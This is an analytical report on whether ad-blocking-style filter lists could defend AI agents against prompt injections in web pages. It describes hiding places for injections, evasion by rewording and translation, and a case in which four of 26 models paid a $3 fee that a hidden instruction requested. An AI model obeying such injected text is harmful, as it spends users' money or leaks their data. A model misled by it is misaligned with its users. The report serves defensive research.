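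*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports that 37.8 percent of the injections were in plain view, compared with 8 percent of the page elements that the web census could recheck. The team used data from the company's own security systems and doesn't say how many pages it counted, so it is hard to tell which figure is closer to what agents encounter. If the higher figure is closer, a filter for hidden text would miss more than a third of injections.

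Sewani's report covers ten injections that Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. Four of the injections were in HTML comments, four were hidden by styling, one was in metadata and one was visible. Stripping comments would have removed only four of the ten, though ten cases are too few to generalize from.

The companies also published the addresses they found, which allows a small test of address lists. Unit 42 listed 16 and Forcepoint 10, with one site in common. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* lists 11, one of which is on Unit 42's list and none on Forcepoint's. The three free lists of dangerous domains described earlier had similarly little in common.

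Zscaler traced ten of its 11 sites to a single GitHub account. Unit 42 had listed only one of the ten, so its list would have left a user exposed to the other nine. One of the sites hid an instruction that presented a $3 payment as a normal step in getting a license key. When Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool and sent them to the site, four paid. Honest software companies also ask for license fees, so a phrase rule would have trouble distinguishing the hidden instruction from an honest request.

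Attackers had little reason to disguise the wording of most known injections, because few of them expected a filter. In Unit 42's data, 85.2 percent relied on persuasion, such as a claim to have special authority. Only about 2 percent used several languages, and a similar share split the instruction into pieces. One exception was a page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount, whose creator tried to get past an AI system that reviews ads. The page contained 24 injection attempts, many of which repeated the same request disguised in different ways.

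## How missed items are found and rules repaired

Once attackers start changing their wording, a list's coverage depends on how soon someone notices the new version and writes a rule for it. In ad blocking, it is usually a user who notices.

### From a missed ad to a new rule

A user who sees an ad can report it through the blocker or on EasyList's public forum. The forum leaves a better record, because editors reply there and often link to the change they made. In *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019) collected the forum's reports from November 2009 to December 2018. They found 23,240 report topics, of which 17,968 were about missed ads and 5,272 about legitimate content the list had blocked.

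*AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2022) describes how editors handle a report, based partly on conversations with list authors. The editor opens the page with the browser's developer tools and looks for the request that delivered the ad. Words such as "ads" or "bid" in an address help identify it, as does knowing the common ad servers. The editor then writes a rule, often blocking the whole domain, and loads the page with and without it to see whether the ad is gone and the rest still works. If something breaks, the editor tries a narrower rule that blocks one subdomain or folder. Pages load different ads on different visits, so the editor repeats the check several times.

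The editor then saves the rule to EasyList's public repository with a note about the site. Smith, Livshits and colleagues (2022), in *Blocked or Broken?*, reproduce one of these changes, which blocks an ad server that an editor had found on the site tinyzonetv.to:

`||sfzover.com^`

Subscribers receive the rule with their next update, which could be up to four days away for much of the period that Alrizah and colleagues studied. Adblock Plus later cut the maximum wait to one day.

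Editors left 29 percent of the missed-ad topics without a reply, though they sometimes fix a problem without saying so. The researchers could confirm only 20.6 percent of the missed-ad reports as correct and 20.8 percent as rejected. The rest had no clear outcome. Of the rejected reports, 63 percent gave too little detail, and 8 percent came from people whose computers had adware, a program that inserts its own ads into pages, so no rule on the list could have helped them.

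### How long a repair takes

To time the repairs, Alrizah and colleagues matched reports to the versions of EasyList that fixed them. They accepted a match only if an editor's reply linked to a change made after the report and within a day of the reply, which left 5,284 reports:

| Type of error | Reports | Average days from report to fix | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed ad | 3,700 | 6.05 | 15.05 |
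| Legitimate content blocked | 1,584 | 2.09 | 5.29 |

The standard deviations are more than twice the averages, so a minority of very slow repairs probably accounts for much of each average. The figures also exclude reports that editors never acted on.

Writing the rule seems to take up only a small part of the time between a report and its fix. Fixes took about half a day on average when an editor reported the missed ad, and 9.3 days when a new forum member did. Editors may report simpler cases, but they also know what details to include and don't have to wait for someone else to read the report.

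Repairs took longer when a site changed an ad to get past an existing rule. An element-hiding rule that relies on a class name stops working once the site renames the class. EasyList had no automatic way to follow the change, so someone had to report the ad again. The researchers found 553 cases in which editors replaced an old rule with a new one for the same site, with an average delay of 10.3 days. The sample is narrow, since 88 percent of the 311 sites involved were clients of one ad network, Yavli.

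EasyList added new ad servers much faster when software searched for them. Some ad networks keep generating new server names, so the list's community ran scripts that watched certain sites for them. Alrizah and colleagues examined traffic records for 6,903 ad-server domains and found that 52 percent stopped getting traffic within three days of being added to the list. Of those, 84 percent had been added on the day their traffic began. The scripts were this fast because the people who wrote them already knew which sites to watch and what a new ad server would look like there.

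### When a rule removes too much

An editor can check a new rule on the site in the report, but not on every other site that it affects. As Smith and colleagues point out, editors learn about most broken pages only after the rule has reached users. One of their examples is a Russian site, mealty.ru, whose catalog page stopped working because a script on it had the same filename as a popular analytics script. An editor fixed it with an exception:

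`@@||mealty.ru/js/ga_events.js$~third-party`

Editors usually make such fixes within about two days of a report, but an error can go unreported for much longer. To measure that delay, Alrizah and colleagues applied old versions of EasyList to archived web pages and reproduced 570 errors. About 15 percent had lasted less than a day before someone reported them, and more than half had lasted over a month. The researchers had no data to measure the same delay for missed ads. People probably notice missed ads sooner, because they can see an unwanted banner but may not know that a page should have contained a link or a form.

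Some of this damage is a side effect of repair, since 54 percent of the rules behind these errors were added to the list to catch missed ads. In about a third of cases, though, a site's designers gave legitimate content a name or address that matched an existing rule.

Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which pages a filter rule would break before the rule is released. They took examples from EasyList's history, where editors label each change as blocking an ad or repairing a page, and recorded how the pages behaved with and without the change. Given one broken page and one working page, the classifier rates the broken one as riskier 88 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to show editors where to look, but the classifier would still make many wrong predictions for a rule that affects thousands of sites.

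Pages broken by an injection filter would be harder to notice than those broken by an ad blocker, because the text is missing only from the agent's copy and the page still looks normal to a person. If the filter deletes a delivery charge because the page's styling hid it until the shopper clicked, the agent may report a lower price, and the user has no reason to suspect the filter. Maintainers could look for such errors by running an agent on a fixed set of ordinary pages with and without each new rule and comparing the answers.

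Some sites deliberately make their pages break when ads are blocked. Alrizah and colleagues found sites that had tied legitimate content to ad elements, so that a rule against the ad also removed the content. Le and colleagues inspected 272 sites by eye and found two that loaded normally, then went blank after detecting that their ads were missing. An attacker could similarly put an instruction in the same sentence as a price that the agent needs. A filter that works on whole sentences would have to remove or keep both.

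### Exceptions that advertisers exploit

An exception can remain on the list after it is no longer needed. Editors added one for shackvideo.com to EasyList in November 2010. The domain's registration lapsed in May 2016, and someone then used the domain to deliver ads. The exception let those ads through until editors noticed in January 2017. Editors cleared out dead exceptions by hand every two or three months, removing 353 domains over the nine years.

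Other exceptions were too loosely written. One rule from January 2014 allowed a particular script on the site redtube.com:

`@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`

The rule has no caret after ".com" to mark the end of the domain name, so it also matches longer names that start the same way. The news site jpost.com served ads from redtube.com.umamdmo.com, a different domain, and added "/adframe.js" to the end of the address. EasyList's community discovered this in November 2016, almost three years after the rule was created.

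An injection filter would need exceptions too, because many tutorials and bug reports quote attacks. The safest exception would cover only one quotation on one page. An exception for a whole security forum would be easier to maintain, but it would let through anything members posted there later.

### Who would report a missed injection

People using an ad blocker can see when an ad gets through, but people using an agent usually don't see the page at all. Even if they looked, they would often find nothing, since most of the known injections were in places that browsers don't display. The effect may be just as hard to spot. If an injected sentence makes an agent recommend one washing machine over another, the recommendation still looks plausible to the user. A stolen access token may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

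The closest evidence from ad blocking is therefore on legitimate content blocked by mistake, where users also had to notice something they couldn't see. More than half of those errors lasted over a month, even though millions of people used the list. The comparison is loose, because broken pages often belong to sites with few visitors, and people have a stronger reason to investigate a stolen password than a missing link.

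If users can't report injections, the list's maintainers need another source.

An agent's software can log every page the model reads and every tool it calls, so an investigator can trace an unexpected payment back to the text that prompted it. But someone has to notice the payment first, or software has to flag actions that don't fit the user's request. The logs also contain users' emails and documents, so many people would not want to share them with the maintainers of a public list.

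The model itself could flag suspicious text, including text it declines to follow. In Nakibly and Babo's replay of the GitHub attacks, four of the five models never followed an injection, so most of the useful reports might come from agents that resisted. Some of these reports would be wrong, since models also flag harmless text. An attacker could also submit false reports to get a competitor's site onto the list. Alrizah and colleagues raised a similar concern about EasyList, where anonymous users filed more of the linked reports than any other group.

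Researchers can send decoy agents with fake accounts and passwords to suspicious pages and watch what they do. This is slow if researchers can detect an injection only when the decoy obeys it. At the 1.6 percent compliance rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, a decoy would have to read about 60 injected pages for each one it obeyed. If one page in 124,000 is injected, it would have to read nearly eight million random pages to find that many. Decoys are more useful for testing pages that another method has already flagged.

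A web crawler misses whatever its developers don't search for, and it can't read private email or pages behind a login. Attackers can also show it a harmless version of the page. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025) found in *PhishLumos* that such cloaking or access errors kept automated scanners from seeing the phishing content at 77 percent of 6,020 confirmed phishing addresses from Japan. Decoy agents would face the same problem if attackers could tell them apart from real ones.

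**Vendor telemetry.** A company that runs agents for millions of people can see the same odd sentence turn up in many sessions, even if no user notices it. The companies that attackers target can sometimes see traces of an attack too. For *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company whose customers were common targets of phishing sites, which imitate a real site to collect passwords. Many of these sites loaded images from the company's servers or sent victims back to its site afterwards, so the company's logs recorded the visits. Those records covered 39.1 percent of the known phishing hostnames aimed at its customers.

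A payment company might likewise notice many agents sending small sums to one new account. Injections that only change a summary would not produce such a pattern. Vendor telemetry looks like the most promising replacement for user reports, but private companies own it, and a shared list would benefit only if they published what they found.

### What the delay costs

The simple model of coverage introduced earlier shows how much these delays matter. With a repair delay of *d* days and a new variant every *r* days that the old rules don't match, it gives:

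coverage = max(0, 1 − *d*/*r*)

If agents read the injected pages at a steady rate, the number of successful attacks before the repair is:

successes = reads per day × *d* × compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of reads in which the agent follows the injected instructions. The table uses 1,000 reads a day and a compliance rate of 1.6 percent. Both figures are only illustrative, because the rate comes from models summarizing pages without tools, and nobody has measured how often real agents read a typical injection.

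| Repair delay *d* | Coverage, new variant every 7 days | Coverage, new variant every 30 days | Successes before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | 97% | 16 |
| 6.05 days | 14% | 80% | 97 |
| 10.3 days | 0% | 66% | 165 |
| 30 days | 0% | 0% | 480 |

The last column applies only if the attacker keeps using the same variant until the repair arrives. If the attacker changes it every seven days and the repair takes 10.3 days, each variant succeeds 112 times and the list prevents none of the attacks.

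The 6.05 and 10.3 days are EasyList's averages for missed ads and changed ad elements, respectively. The 6.05 days cover only the time from the report to the editor's change to the list, so the full delay for a missed ad was longer. The 30-day row is closer to the delay for blocked legitimate content, which people often took more than a month to report.

EasyList copes with delays of this length because most ads change slowly. For *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019), Drazner, Jonker and colleagues visited 5,000 popular sites daily for 120 days in 2017 and checked whether EasyList's rules still matched on the sites where those rules had worked before. The share that matched fell by about 0.13 percentage points a day, or 10 points over 75 days, with no clear decline after that. Some of the fall may have come from sites changing advertising companies for other reasons.

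If rules kept failing at 0.13 percent a day, the average rule would last about 770 days. With a repair delay of 10.3 days, the model gives coverage of almost 99 percent. EasyList's real coverage is lower, because the calculation leaves out ads that the list never had a rule for. Still, the calculation shows that volunteers who need a week or two per repair can keep up with most advertisers but would fall far behind an attacker who changed the text every week.

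The right value of *r* also depends on the rule. An attacker can defeat a phrase rule by rewording the injection, but has to move the text out of the comments to defeat a rule that deletes HTML comments. Maintainers can therefore gain as much from rules that last longer as from faster repairs.

### How the model compares with phishing blocklists

Phishing blocklists are a harder test than ad blocking because phishing sites often disappear within days or hours. Major browsers check addresses against these lists and warn the user about a match.

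Over a year starting in October 2018, Oest and colleagues tracked 4.8 million visits that identifiable customers of the financial company made to phishing pages. An average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security organizations detected it nearly nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect.

With *d* at 8.7 hours and *r* at 21.2 hours, the model gives coverage of 59 percent. But 63 percent of the victims had already visited by the time of detection, so even instant warnings could have protected only 37 percent. The model overestimates coverage here because it assumes a steady rate of visits, whereas phishing emails go out in batches and most people who click do so early.

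Whether the model is equally optimistic for injections depends on when agents read the text. A product page may attract agents at a similar rate for months. An agent that sorts new GitHub issues reads each one soon after someone files it, so a rule that arrives the next day can help only if the attacker reuses the text elsewhere. However, more than half of the known GitHub attacks targeted one particular agent.

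Averages also hide the most harmful attacks. The largest 10 percent of the phishing attacks accounted for 89 percent of the victims, and some stayed online for up to nine months. A late rule could still protect many people from an attack like that. However, these attacks lasted partly because they were hard to detect, so the list was also less likely to catch them.

More recent measurements don't show that lists have caught up. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked phishing sites every 30 minutes and found a median lifespan of 5.5 hours and a mean of 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the list used by Chrome, Firefox and Safari, detected only 18.4 percent of the sites, after an average of 4.5 days. *7 Days Later* also reports that 84 percent of the sites were offline before Safe Browsing detected them.

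Other studies report longer delays because they measure from an earlier point. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median of 16.3 days between when a phishing domain is registered and when it appears on a blocklist. For legitimate domains that attackers had taken over, the median was 86 days. Part of that time passed before any attack began, so these figures can't be used as *d* in the model.

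Good reports improve detection. For *PhishLang* (2024), researchers submitted phishing addresses that the major blocklists had missed. Safe Browsing's detection of sites that used scripts to avoid scanners then rose from 35 to 73 percent, and Microsoft SmartScreen's detection of another type of evasive site rose from 18 to 86 percent. The blocklists could evidently handle many of these sites once someone reported them, but had failed to find them on their own.

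### Writing rules automatically

AutoFR, a system that Le and colleagues built, can write filter rules in minutes by automating the editor's routine of trying a rule and looking at the result. It records ten visits to a site and lists the possible rules, from those that cover whole domains down to those that cover single folders. It then tests the rules on the recordings, and a rule scores well if ads disappear and other images and text remain. It tests the rules that have scored best so far more often, and moves to narrower rules when a broad one removes too much.

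Using recordings cut AutoFR's average time per site from about 13 hours to 1.6 minutes, although some sites took nine minutes. On popular sites where the rules left at least 90 percent of the other content in place, AutoFR's rules blocked 86 percent of ads and EasyList's blocked 87 percent. Six months later, only 6 percent of the sites needed new rules.

AutoFR still needs a person to choose the sites and decide whether to publish the rules. It also relies on a program that detects ads by the small logos that label many of them as ads. Injections carry no such logo, but a similar system could run an agent with and without a passage and check whether its actions changed. Most injections have no effect on most models, so the system might need many runs to detect a dangerous one.

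Language models can write rules from a single example. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) tested a system from their own company, Sublime Security, that writes rules for detecting malicious email. They hid one human-written rule at a time, gave the system one email that the rule would have caught, and compared the new rule with the hidden one on about 45,000 messages. The 11 new rules in the comparison each cost $1.51 to $5.13 to write.

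In total, the system's rules made 740 correct detections and 16 false ones, while the human rules made 3,345 and 66. About 98 percent of detections were correct in both cases, but the system's rules made less than a quarter as many correct detections. The comparison favors the human authors, who had seen many examples of each attack. Narrow rules would still be a serious weakness in an injection list, because an attacker could evade them with a small rewording.

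Chiba and colleagues built a system to write broader rules. It starts from one phishing address and looks for others that share its servers, security certificates or naming patterns. It then drafts 7 to 10 possible rules and tests them against a database of scanned sites. This took a median of 60 seconds and cost $0.25 on average. In the median campaign, the rules matched 100 percent of known addresses, compared with 2.2 percent when the system wrote a single rule without testing alternatives.

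Chiba and colleagues also report that the rules came a median of eight days before experts confirmed the sites. They must have reconstructed that lead time from old records, because the language model they used dates from April 2025 and their phishing data ends in March. The method also depends on attackers setting up many sites in similar ways, so it would do little against an injection in a product review, where the servers and certificates belong to an honest shop.

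All of these systems shorten the middle stage of the repair, between discovering the injection and delivering the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay of 10.3 days consists of 5 days to discover the injection, 5 to write and approve a rule, and 0.3 to deliver it. If software made the writing and approval instant, the delay would fall to 5.3 days, and coverage against an attacker who changes the text every week would rise from zero to 24 percent. Making the discovery instant as well would raise it to 96 percent. Faster writing therefore helps most when something other than a user's complaint finds the injection, as the scripts did for EasyList's ad servers. Attackers can use language models too, and if they rewrite their text every day, a one-day delay leaves the list with no coverage.

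## How advertisers get around rules and how injected text can do the same

An advertiser whose ads are blocked can change whatever the rule matches. Alrizah and colleagues described 15 ways of getting past EasyList, based mainly on nine years of its records. Advertisers can move the ad to a new address, alter the page around it, or deliver it by a route the blocker doesn't check. People who write injections can make similar changes, usually with less money and effort.

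### New domains

A network rule that blocks a domain stops working when the ads start coming from a different one. The ad network PopAds switched domains more than any other. By January 2019, EasyList's editors had listed 8,541 of its domains, or about ten a day since September 2016. Propellerads came next with 910.

During their 74-day crawl, Snyder and colleagues saw files move to a new domain 1,612 times. One company replaced cs03.etcodes.com with cs03.et-cod.com, which looks much the same to a person but doesn't match a rule that blocks etcodes.com.

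An ad network that changes its domain has to put the new name in its customers' pages. If its code does this automatically, each change costs little more than registering a name. EasyList's community responded with the monitoring scripts described earlier, which often detected a new domain on its first day. The list also accumulated abandoned names, because the editors removed only 38 of the PopAds domains.

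An attacker who runs their own websites can change domains in the same way. Against a phrase list, an attacker can reword the injection instead.

Attackers can also translate their text. Ad-blocking volunteers have a similar problem on Facebook, where a rule that looks for the word "Sponsored" fails for anyone who uses the site in another language. Facebook has to choose one translation of the label for each language, so volunteers can add those to the rule. But an injection has no set wording in any language, so a translated phrase list would catch only the stock phrases.

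### Changed paths, names and page code

Many rules match part of an address instead of a domain. When a general EasyList rule blocked etherscan.io's banner folder, "/images/ad/", the site moved the banner to "/images/gen/". Snyder and colleagues found 73 addresses that no longer contained a word such as "ad" and 176 that no longer contained banner dimensions, which some rules also match. Alrizah and colleagues found 644 sites that had changed the path to their ads. Almost half were clients of Yavli, the network behind most of the renamed page elements.

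An advertiser can easily rename a folder from "/images/ad/" to "/images/gen/", which makes its ads harder to block. A rule against "/images/ad/" works on any site, but the new name could also match ordinary pictures elsewhere, so the editor has to restrict the new rule to one site. An attacker gains the same advantage by leaving out stock phrases. The filter then has only ordinary words to match, and even "new instructions" produced many false matches on GitHub.

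A site can also generate different page code for each visit, so that names change before a rule can match them. Alrizah and colleagues found 15 sites that did this. They found none that encrypted entire addresses, a stronger version that other researchers had proposed. EasyList's editors began using two new kinds of condition, which select part of a page by the elements or text inside it. Of the rules that used these conditions, 57 percent targeted Facebook.

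The counterpart for injections is a program that rewords the text for every page, which is easy with a language model. A filter would then have to match something other than the wording, such as the styling that hides the text.

Blockers mainly check the requests that a page makes, so some ad networks delivered ads through WebSocket, a connection that lets a server keep sending data without a new request for each item. Others used WebRTC, a browser feature for live communication such as video calls. EasyList's editors eventually listed 291 sites and 137 ad servers for using WebSocket, and 220 sites and 139 ad servers for using WebRTC. To block the WebRTC ads, Adblock Plus had to intercept the browser function that opens the connection.

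EasyList couldn't stop sites from opening a clicked link in a new tab and turning the old tab into an ad. Users reported this trick in May 2015, and the list still couldn't block it when Alrizah and colleagues published their study in 2019. By then, Chrome had blocked it in the browser itself.

An injection filter that checks only a page's text has the same weakness if the agent also reads images or attached documents. Adding phrases to the list won't help until developers change the filter to check images and documents too.

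### Ads and trackers at the site's own address

First-party serving means delivering ads or trackers from the visited site's own address, so that rules based on addresses can't single them out. CNN's site, for example, loaded a file from turner.com until EasyList blocked it, and then loaded the same file from cdn.cnn.com. Snyder and colleagues found 84 such moves.

Other sites put the ad code directly into the page, so there is no separate script to block. In May 2018, EasyList's editors began adding rules that make the browser refuse these inline scripts, and within six months the rules covered 142 sites. Such rules can also disable inline scripts that the page needs.

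Many trackers now store their identifiers under the visited site's name. Böttger and colleagues found signs of first-party or server-side tracking on over 54 percent of the sites they analyzed. They counted any site with a long-lived first-party cookie that seemed to identify the visitor, even if another company's script had set it. Their browser also refused third-party cookies, so some sites may have fallen back on first-party ones. Only 8 percent of the requests for these scripts went to the visited site's own address, so in most cases a rule could still block the script by its domain.

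Some sites go further and use server-side tracking, such as the forwarding of Google Analytics data described earlier. The address differs from site to site, so in the worst case the list needs a rule for each site. *SST-Guard* reports that 4.2 percent of the 150,000 most popular sites use server-side Google Analytics.

These sites have to set up the forwarding themselves and often need an extra server. About 82 percent of them used a separate subdomain, and most of those subdomains ran outside the site's usual hosting, mainly on Google's cloud.

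EasyPrivacy still blocked most of the Google Analytics requests, as described earlier, but it relied heavily on Google's default settings. Three kinds of pattern accounted for about 90 percent of the blocked requests:

- the default path, which ends in "/collect"
- an identifier starting with "G-" in its usual place in the address
- settings that Google's server software adds

A site can change all of these. On 166 sites, EasyPrivacy blocked none of the requests. In another measurement, researchers found 223 sites using a tool from Stape.io that encodes the usual parameters as a string of letters and digits. This hides the parameters from existing rules, but the default text always becomes the same string, which is how the researchers found the sites. One new rule against that string could probably block the requests on all 223 sites until Stape.io changed the encoding. Attackers who disguise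 their injections with the same tool might leave a similar shared pattern.

EasyPrivacy's maintainers added 26 rules after the researchers reported the gaps. Böttger and colleagues derived another 181 rules from the parameters in tracking addresses. In their tests, these rules blocked 63 percent more first-party tracking requests than the existing lists and broke few pages.

Posting injected text on a trusted site is the counterpart of first-party ad serving. An ad company needs the site's permission and some of its engineers' time, while an attacker needs only a review form or a job listing. If a shop's server combines reviews from several sources, the agent may not be able to tell where each one came from.

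However, a site that serves its own ads wants people to see them, while a shop usually doesn't want injections in its reviews. The shop can delete them, or mark which text came from outsiders so an agent can treat it more cautiously. Ad-blocking volunteers can rarely expect such help from the sites they filter.

### How often advertisers react

Snyder and colleagues found no general tendency for advertisers to evade new rules, while Alrizah and colleagues found that adding an ad-server domain to a filter list often changed the domain's traffic. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

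Snyder and colleagues looked at rules that EasyList gained during their crawl and kept for at least 14 days. They used exact contents to identify the files that each rule blocked, then checked whether those files changed address more often after the rule was added. Some did, but the amount of blocking generally didn't fall back over time, as it would have if most advertisers had been evading the rules.

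Alrizah and colleagues compared the traffic of 1,400 ad-server domains before and after EasyList listed them. The change was statistically significant for 61 percent of the domains. Traffic can fall because blockers stop the requests or because the ad network abandons the domain, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two causes. The other 39 percent may have had few visitors who used a blocker.

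Both studies probably missed many of the fastest reactions. The traffic test used 30 records from before each domain was listed, which would exclude any domain EasyList caught on its first day. Earlier figures from the same study imply there were about 3,000 such domains.

Snyder and colleagues tracked only files of at least 50 kilobytes whose contents stayed exactly the same, so they would have missed a network that changed its script along with its address. Their crawler also let every request through, so it would not have triggered the switch on sites that use a backup address only after a request fails.

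Some of the 1,612 domain changes may not have been evasion. In 499 of them, a file moved from one of Google's advertising domains to google.com, which Google may have done for other reasons.

Most likely, a few networks react constantly to filter rules while most advertisers do nothing. PopAds and Yavli account for a large part of the known evasion. Drazner and colleagues measured a slow loss of working rules, which also suggests that most advertisers don't move their ads.

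### Facebook and the volunteers

Facebook, unusually, sells its own ads and delivers them from its own servers. AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026) points out that this lets the company change its ad technology freely.

In August 2016, Facebook changed its desktop site's code so that ad blockers could no longer recognize its ads. Andrew Bosworth, a vice president who ran its ad business, said ad-blocking companies had invited Facebook to pay them to let its ads through, according to Fortune (2016). He said the company would instead give users more control over which ads they saw. Two days after that article, Adblock Plus announced that EasyList's community had already updated the list to block the new ads, Fortune reported. A day later, Facebook was rolling out a fix to get past the update.

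Facebook could make changes fairly easily, and Adblock Plus had to respond to each one. According to Fortune, $1 billion in desktop ad revenue was at stake. The article also argued that blockers would need to recognize the text of ads, which would take a large investment.

The volunteers who write uBlock Origin's own filter lists kept trying to block Facebook's ads for years, as their public GitHub thread, *ALL facebook.com issues*, shows. At one point, Facebook wrote the label on its ads as "SpSonSsoSredS" and used styling to hide the extra letters, so that people saw "Sponsored". For about ten weeks, a rule could identify ads by matching the scrambled word, because only ads contained it. Facebook then added the same letters to ordinary posts and hid them all there, so any rule that matched the scrambled word would also remove posts from users' friends.

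An attacker could similarly weaken a phrase list by spreading one of its phrases across harmless pages. The maintainers would then have to drop the rule for that phrase or accept many more false positives.

Some of the volunteers' attempts to block the ads had side effects. One rule hid every post and left only the comments and reactions, and another seemed to make the news feed reload endlessly.

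In 2024, a contributor posted a rule that checked the data behind Facebook's search results and removed any result with an ad identifier. Another user confirmed that it worked regardless of language. Facebook can easily scramble a label that only people read, but its own software presumably needs the identifier.

In August 2026, uBlock Origin's volunteers stopped maintaining its Facebook ad filters and marked Facebook's ads as "wontfix", a label for problems that developers don't plan to fix (Cebron, *Facebook is too tough. uBlock Origin has given in*, 2026). A member of the team announced the decision on Reddit and called Facebook a "disgusting anti-user site" (Shopifreaks, *uBlock Origin stops maintaining its Facebook ad filters*, 2026).

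WinFuture's *Eklige Anti-Nutzer-Seite* (2026) quotes more of the statement, in German. The team member accuses Facebook of watching open-source projects, which do all their work in public, and countering them so that it can show malicious ads. The team member also says that the developers who do this earn seven-figure dollar salaries, urges users to complain to Facebook as harshly as they can, and says that continuing to visit the site is the worst thing they could do.

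The core team has only three or four people, according to WinFuture. They have left the existing rules in place, but they won't repair them when Facebook changes its code again. Other programmers can still submit new rules.

AdGuard, the company behind another popular blocker, said it would keep updating its own Facebook rules, in a statement that Parkinsond reposted on a security forum (*Hot Take uBO filter list for Facebook*). uBlock Origin users who subscribe to AdGuard's list don't get the full benefit. A uBlock Origin team member explained that some of AdGuard's Facebook rules are now small programs that run in the page, which uBlock Origin doesn't support.

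AdGuard's decision suggests that a team with more resources and more powerful rules can still block Facebook's ads, although AfterDawn's headline calls them "impossible to block". The volunteers kept up for years before the work became too much for them, which suggests that a list can fail because its maintainers give up, even if they could still write a working rule.

A site owner who rewrites an injection whenever a public list changes would pose a similar problem. An agent could avoid that site unless its user needs something there. Many people use a blocker on Facebook because they want to keep using the site.

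### What it costs to get past a rule

Getting past a rule is worthwhile when:

gain per day × days until the next rule > cost of the change

Suppose an ad network earns $50 a day from people with blockers, and editors take six days to list a new domain. Each new domain then brings in $300, which easily covers registering a name but not getting a thousand customers to edit their pages. If a script lists the domain within two hours, the gain falls to about $4. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how updating the list faster can discourage evasion as well as limit its effect.

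This also helps explain why Facebook reacted when most advertisers didn't. It had a lot of revenue at stake, and its own engineers could make the change. Injections are usually even cheaper to change:

| Change by an advertiser | Main cost | Counterpart for an injection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | Registering it and updating customers' pages | Rewording or translation | A few minutes' work |
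| New path or element name | Small edits to each site | Leaving out stock phrases | A few minutes' work |
| Randomized page code | Software to build each page differently | New wording on every page | A small fee for using a language model |
| New delivery route | Engineering work, wasted if blockers catch up | Text in an image or document | Little, but some agents won't read it |
| First-party serving | The site's cooperation and often an extra server | Posting on a trusted site | An account or a listing fee, with a risk of deletion |

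So far, few attackers have needed to make these changes, because few expect a filter. If filters became common, attackers would gain more by evading them, and doing so would still take almost no effort.

Ads are also harder to disguise than injected text because people have to be able to read them on the screen, even if their code is scrambled. Many must carry a label. The companies behind them need lasting relationships with the sites that show them, so EasyList's community could find new ad servers by watching those sites.

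Tracking has similar limits. According to *SST-Guard*, Google Analytics expects its data in a certain format, and changing that format would break existing setups on millions of sites.

An injection can work without any person seeing it, and the attacker can disappear after one success. But the model has to both interpret the injected text correctly and follow it. Models rarely followed injections in the web tests described earlier, and they may be even less likely to follow text rewritten to pass a filter.

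An attack meant to steal money or passwords usually has to tell the agent where to send them. A payment account is harder to replace than a sentence, so a list of known accounts might stay useful for longer than a list of phrases. Such a list wouldn't help against an injection that promotes a product. That injection has to name the product, but a filter that blocked the name would also block honest reviews.

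Attackers can also download a public filter list and revise their text until no rule matches it. Advertisers can do the same with their ads, and uBlock Origin's volunteers believe that Facebook watched their work for this purpose. Keeping the list secret would make such testing harder, but it would also prevent outside volunteers from checking or correcting the rules.

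## How websites detect ad blockers and how pages can detect agents

A website can use an anti-adblock script instead of disguising its ads. The script is code on a page that detects an ad blocker and reacts to it. Websites can also try to recognize AI agents and show them pages that people never see.

### How an anti-adblock script works

An anti-adblock script runs in the visitor's browser along with the page's other code. It looks for signs that a blocker has removed either a real ad or bait that the site added to detect blockers.

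Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, reproduce a simple script from a real site:

1. The page includes a box that contains only a blank space. Its class is `banner_ads`, a name that makes ad blockers hide it.
2. The script finds the box and measures its height, which is zero if a blocker has hidden it.
3. If the height is zero, the script shows a warning and then sends the visitor to a subscription page.

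A bait can also be a file. Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian (2017), in *The Ad Wars*, found one on numerama.com, which requested a file called ads.js that set a variable named `canRunAds`. A general EasyList rule blocked files with that name. If the variable was missing, the site's script concluded that the visitor had a blocker. EasyList's editors fixed this with an exception that lets the bait load:

`@@||numerama.com/ads.js`

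More elaborate scripts use several baits. PageFair, a company that sells anti-adblock services, used six baits (two page elements and several images and scripts) and recorded the result for each.

Some sites that detect an ad blocker lock the page until the visitor turns it off, and others ask for a donation. Zhu and his co-authors found that memeburn.com replaced a blocked banner with an ad for its own podcasts. Another site, englishforum.ch, reported the blocker to Google Analytics without showing the visitor anything.

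### How many sites check for blockers

Estimates vary widely because researchers have used different methods:

| Method | Sites tested | Share with anti-adblock code |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting scripts by hand (2016) | Top 5,000 | At least 6.7% |
| Matching archived pages against EasyList's anti-adblock rules (2017) | Top 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Matching archived pages against Anti-Adblock Killer (2017) | Top 5,000 | 8.7% |
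| Comparing script behavior with and without a blocker (2018) | Top 10,000 | 30.5% |
| Matching daily visits against Nano Defender (2019) | Top 5,000 | 13.3% |

The first estimate comes from Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues (2016), in *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, who traced the scripts to 12 suppliers.

Iqbal and his co-authors used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages, to collect one copy a month of each site's homepage from August 2011 to July 2016. They tested each copy against the filter lists of that time. One list, Anti-Adblock Killer, was written to counter anti-adblock scripts. Over 98 percent of the sites it matched used scripts from outside suppliers, so a rule against one supplier could work on many sites.

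EasyList's low figure partly reflects its policy. Drazner and colleagues point out that the list's editors act against an anti-adblock script only if the script limits what the site can do or seriously disrupts browsing.

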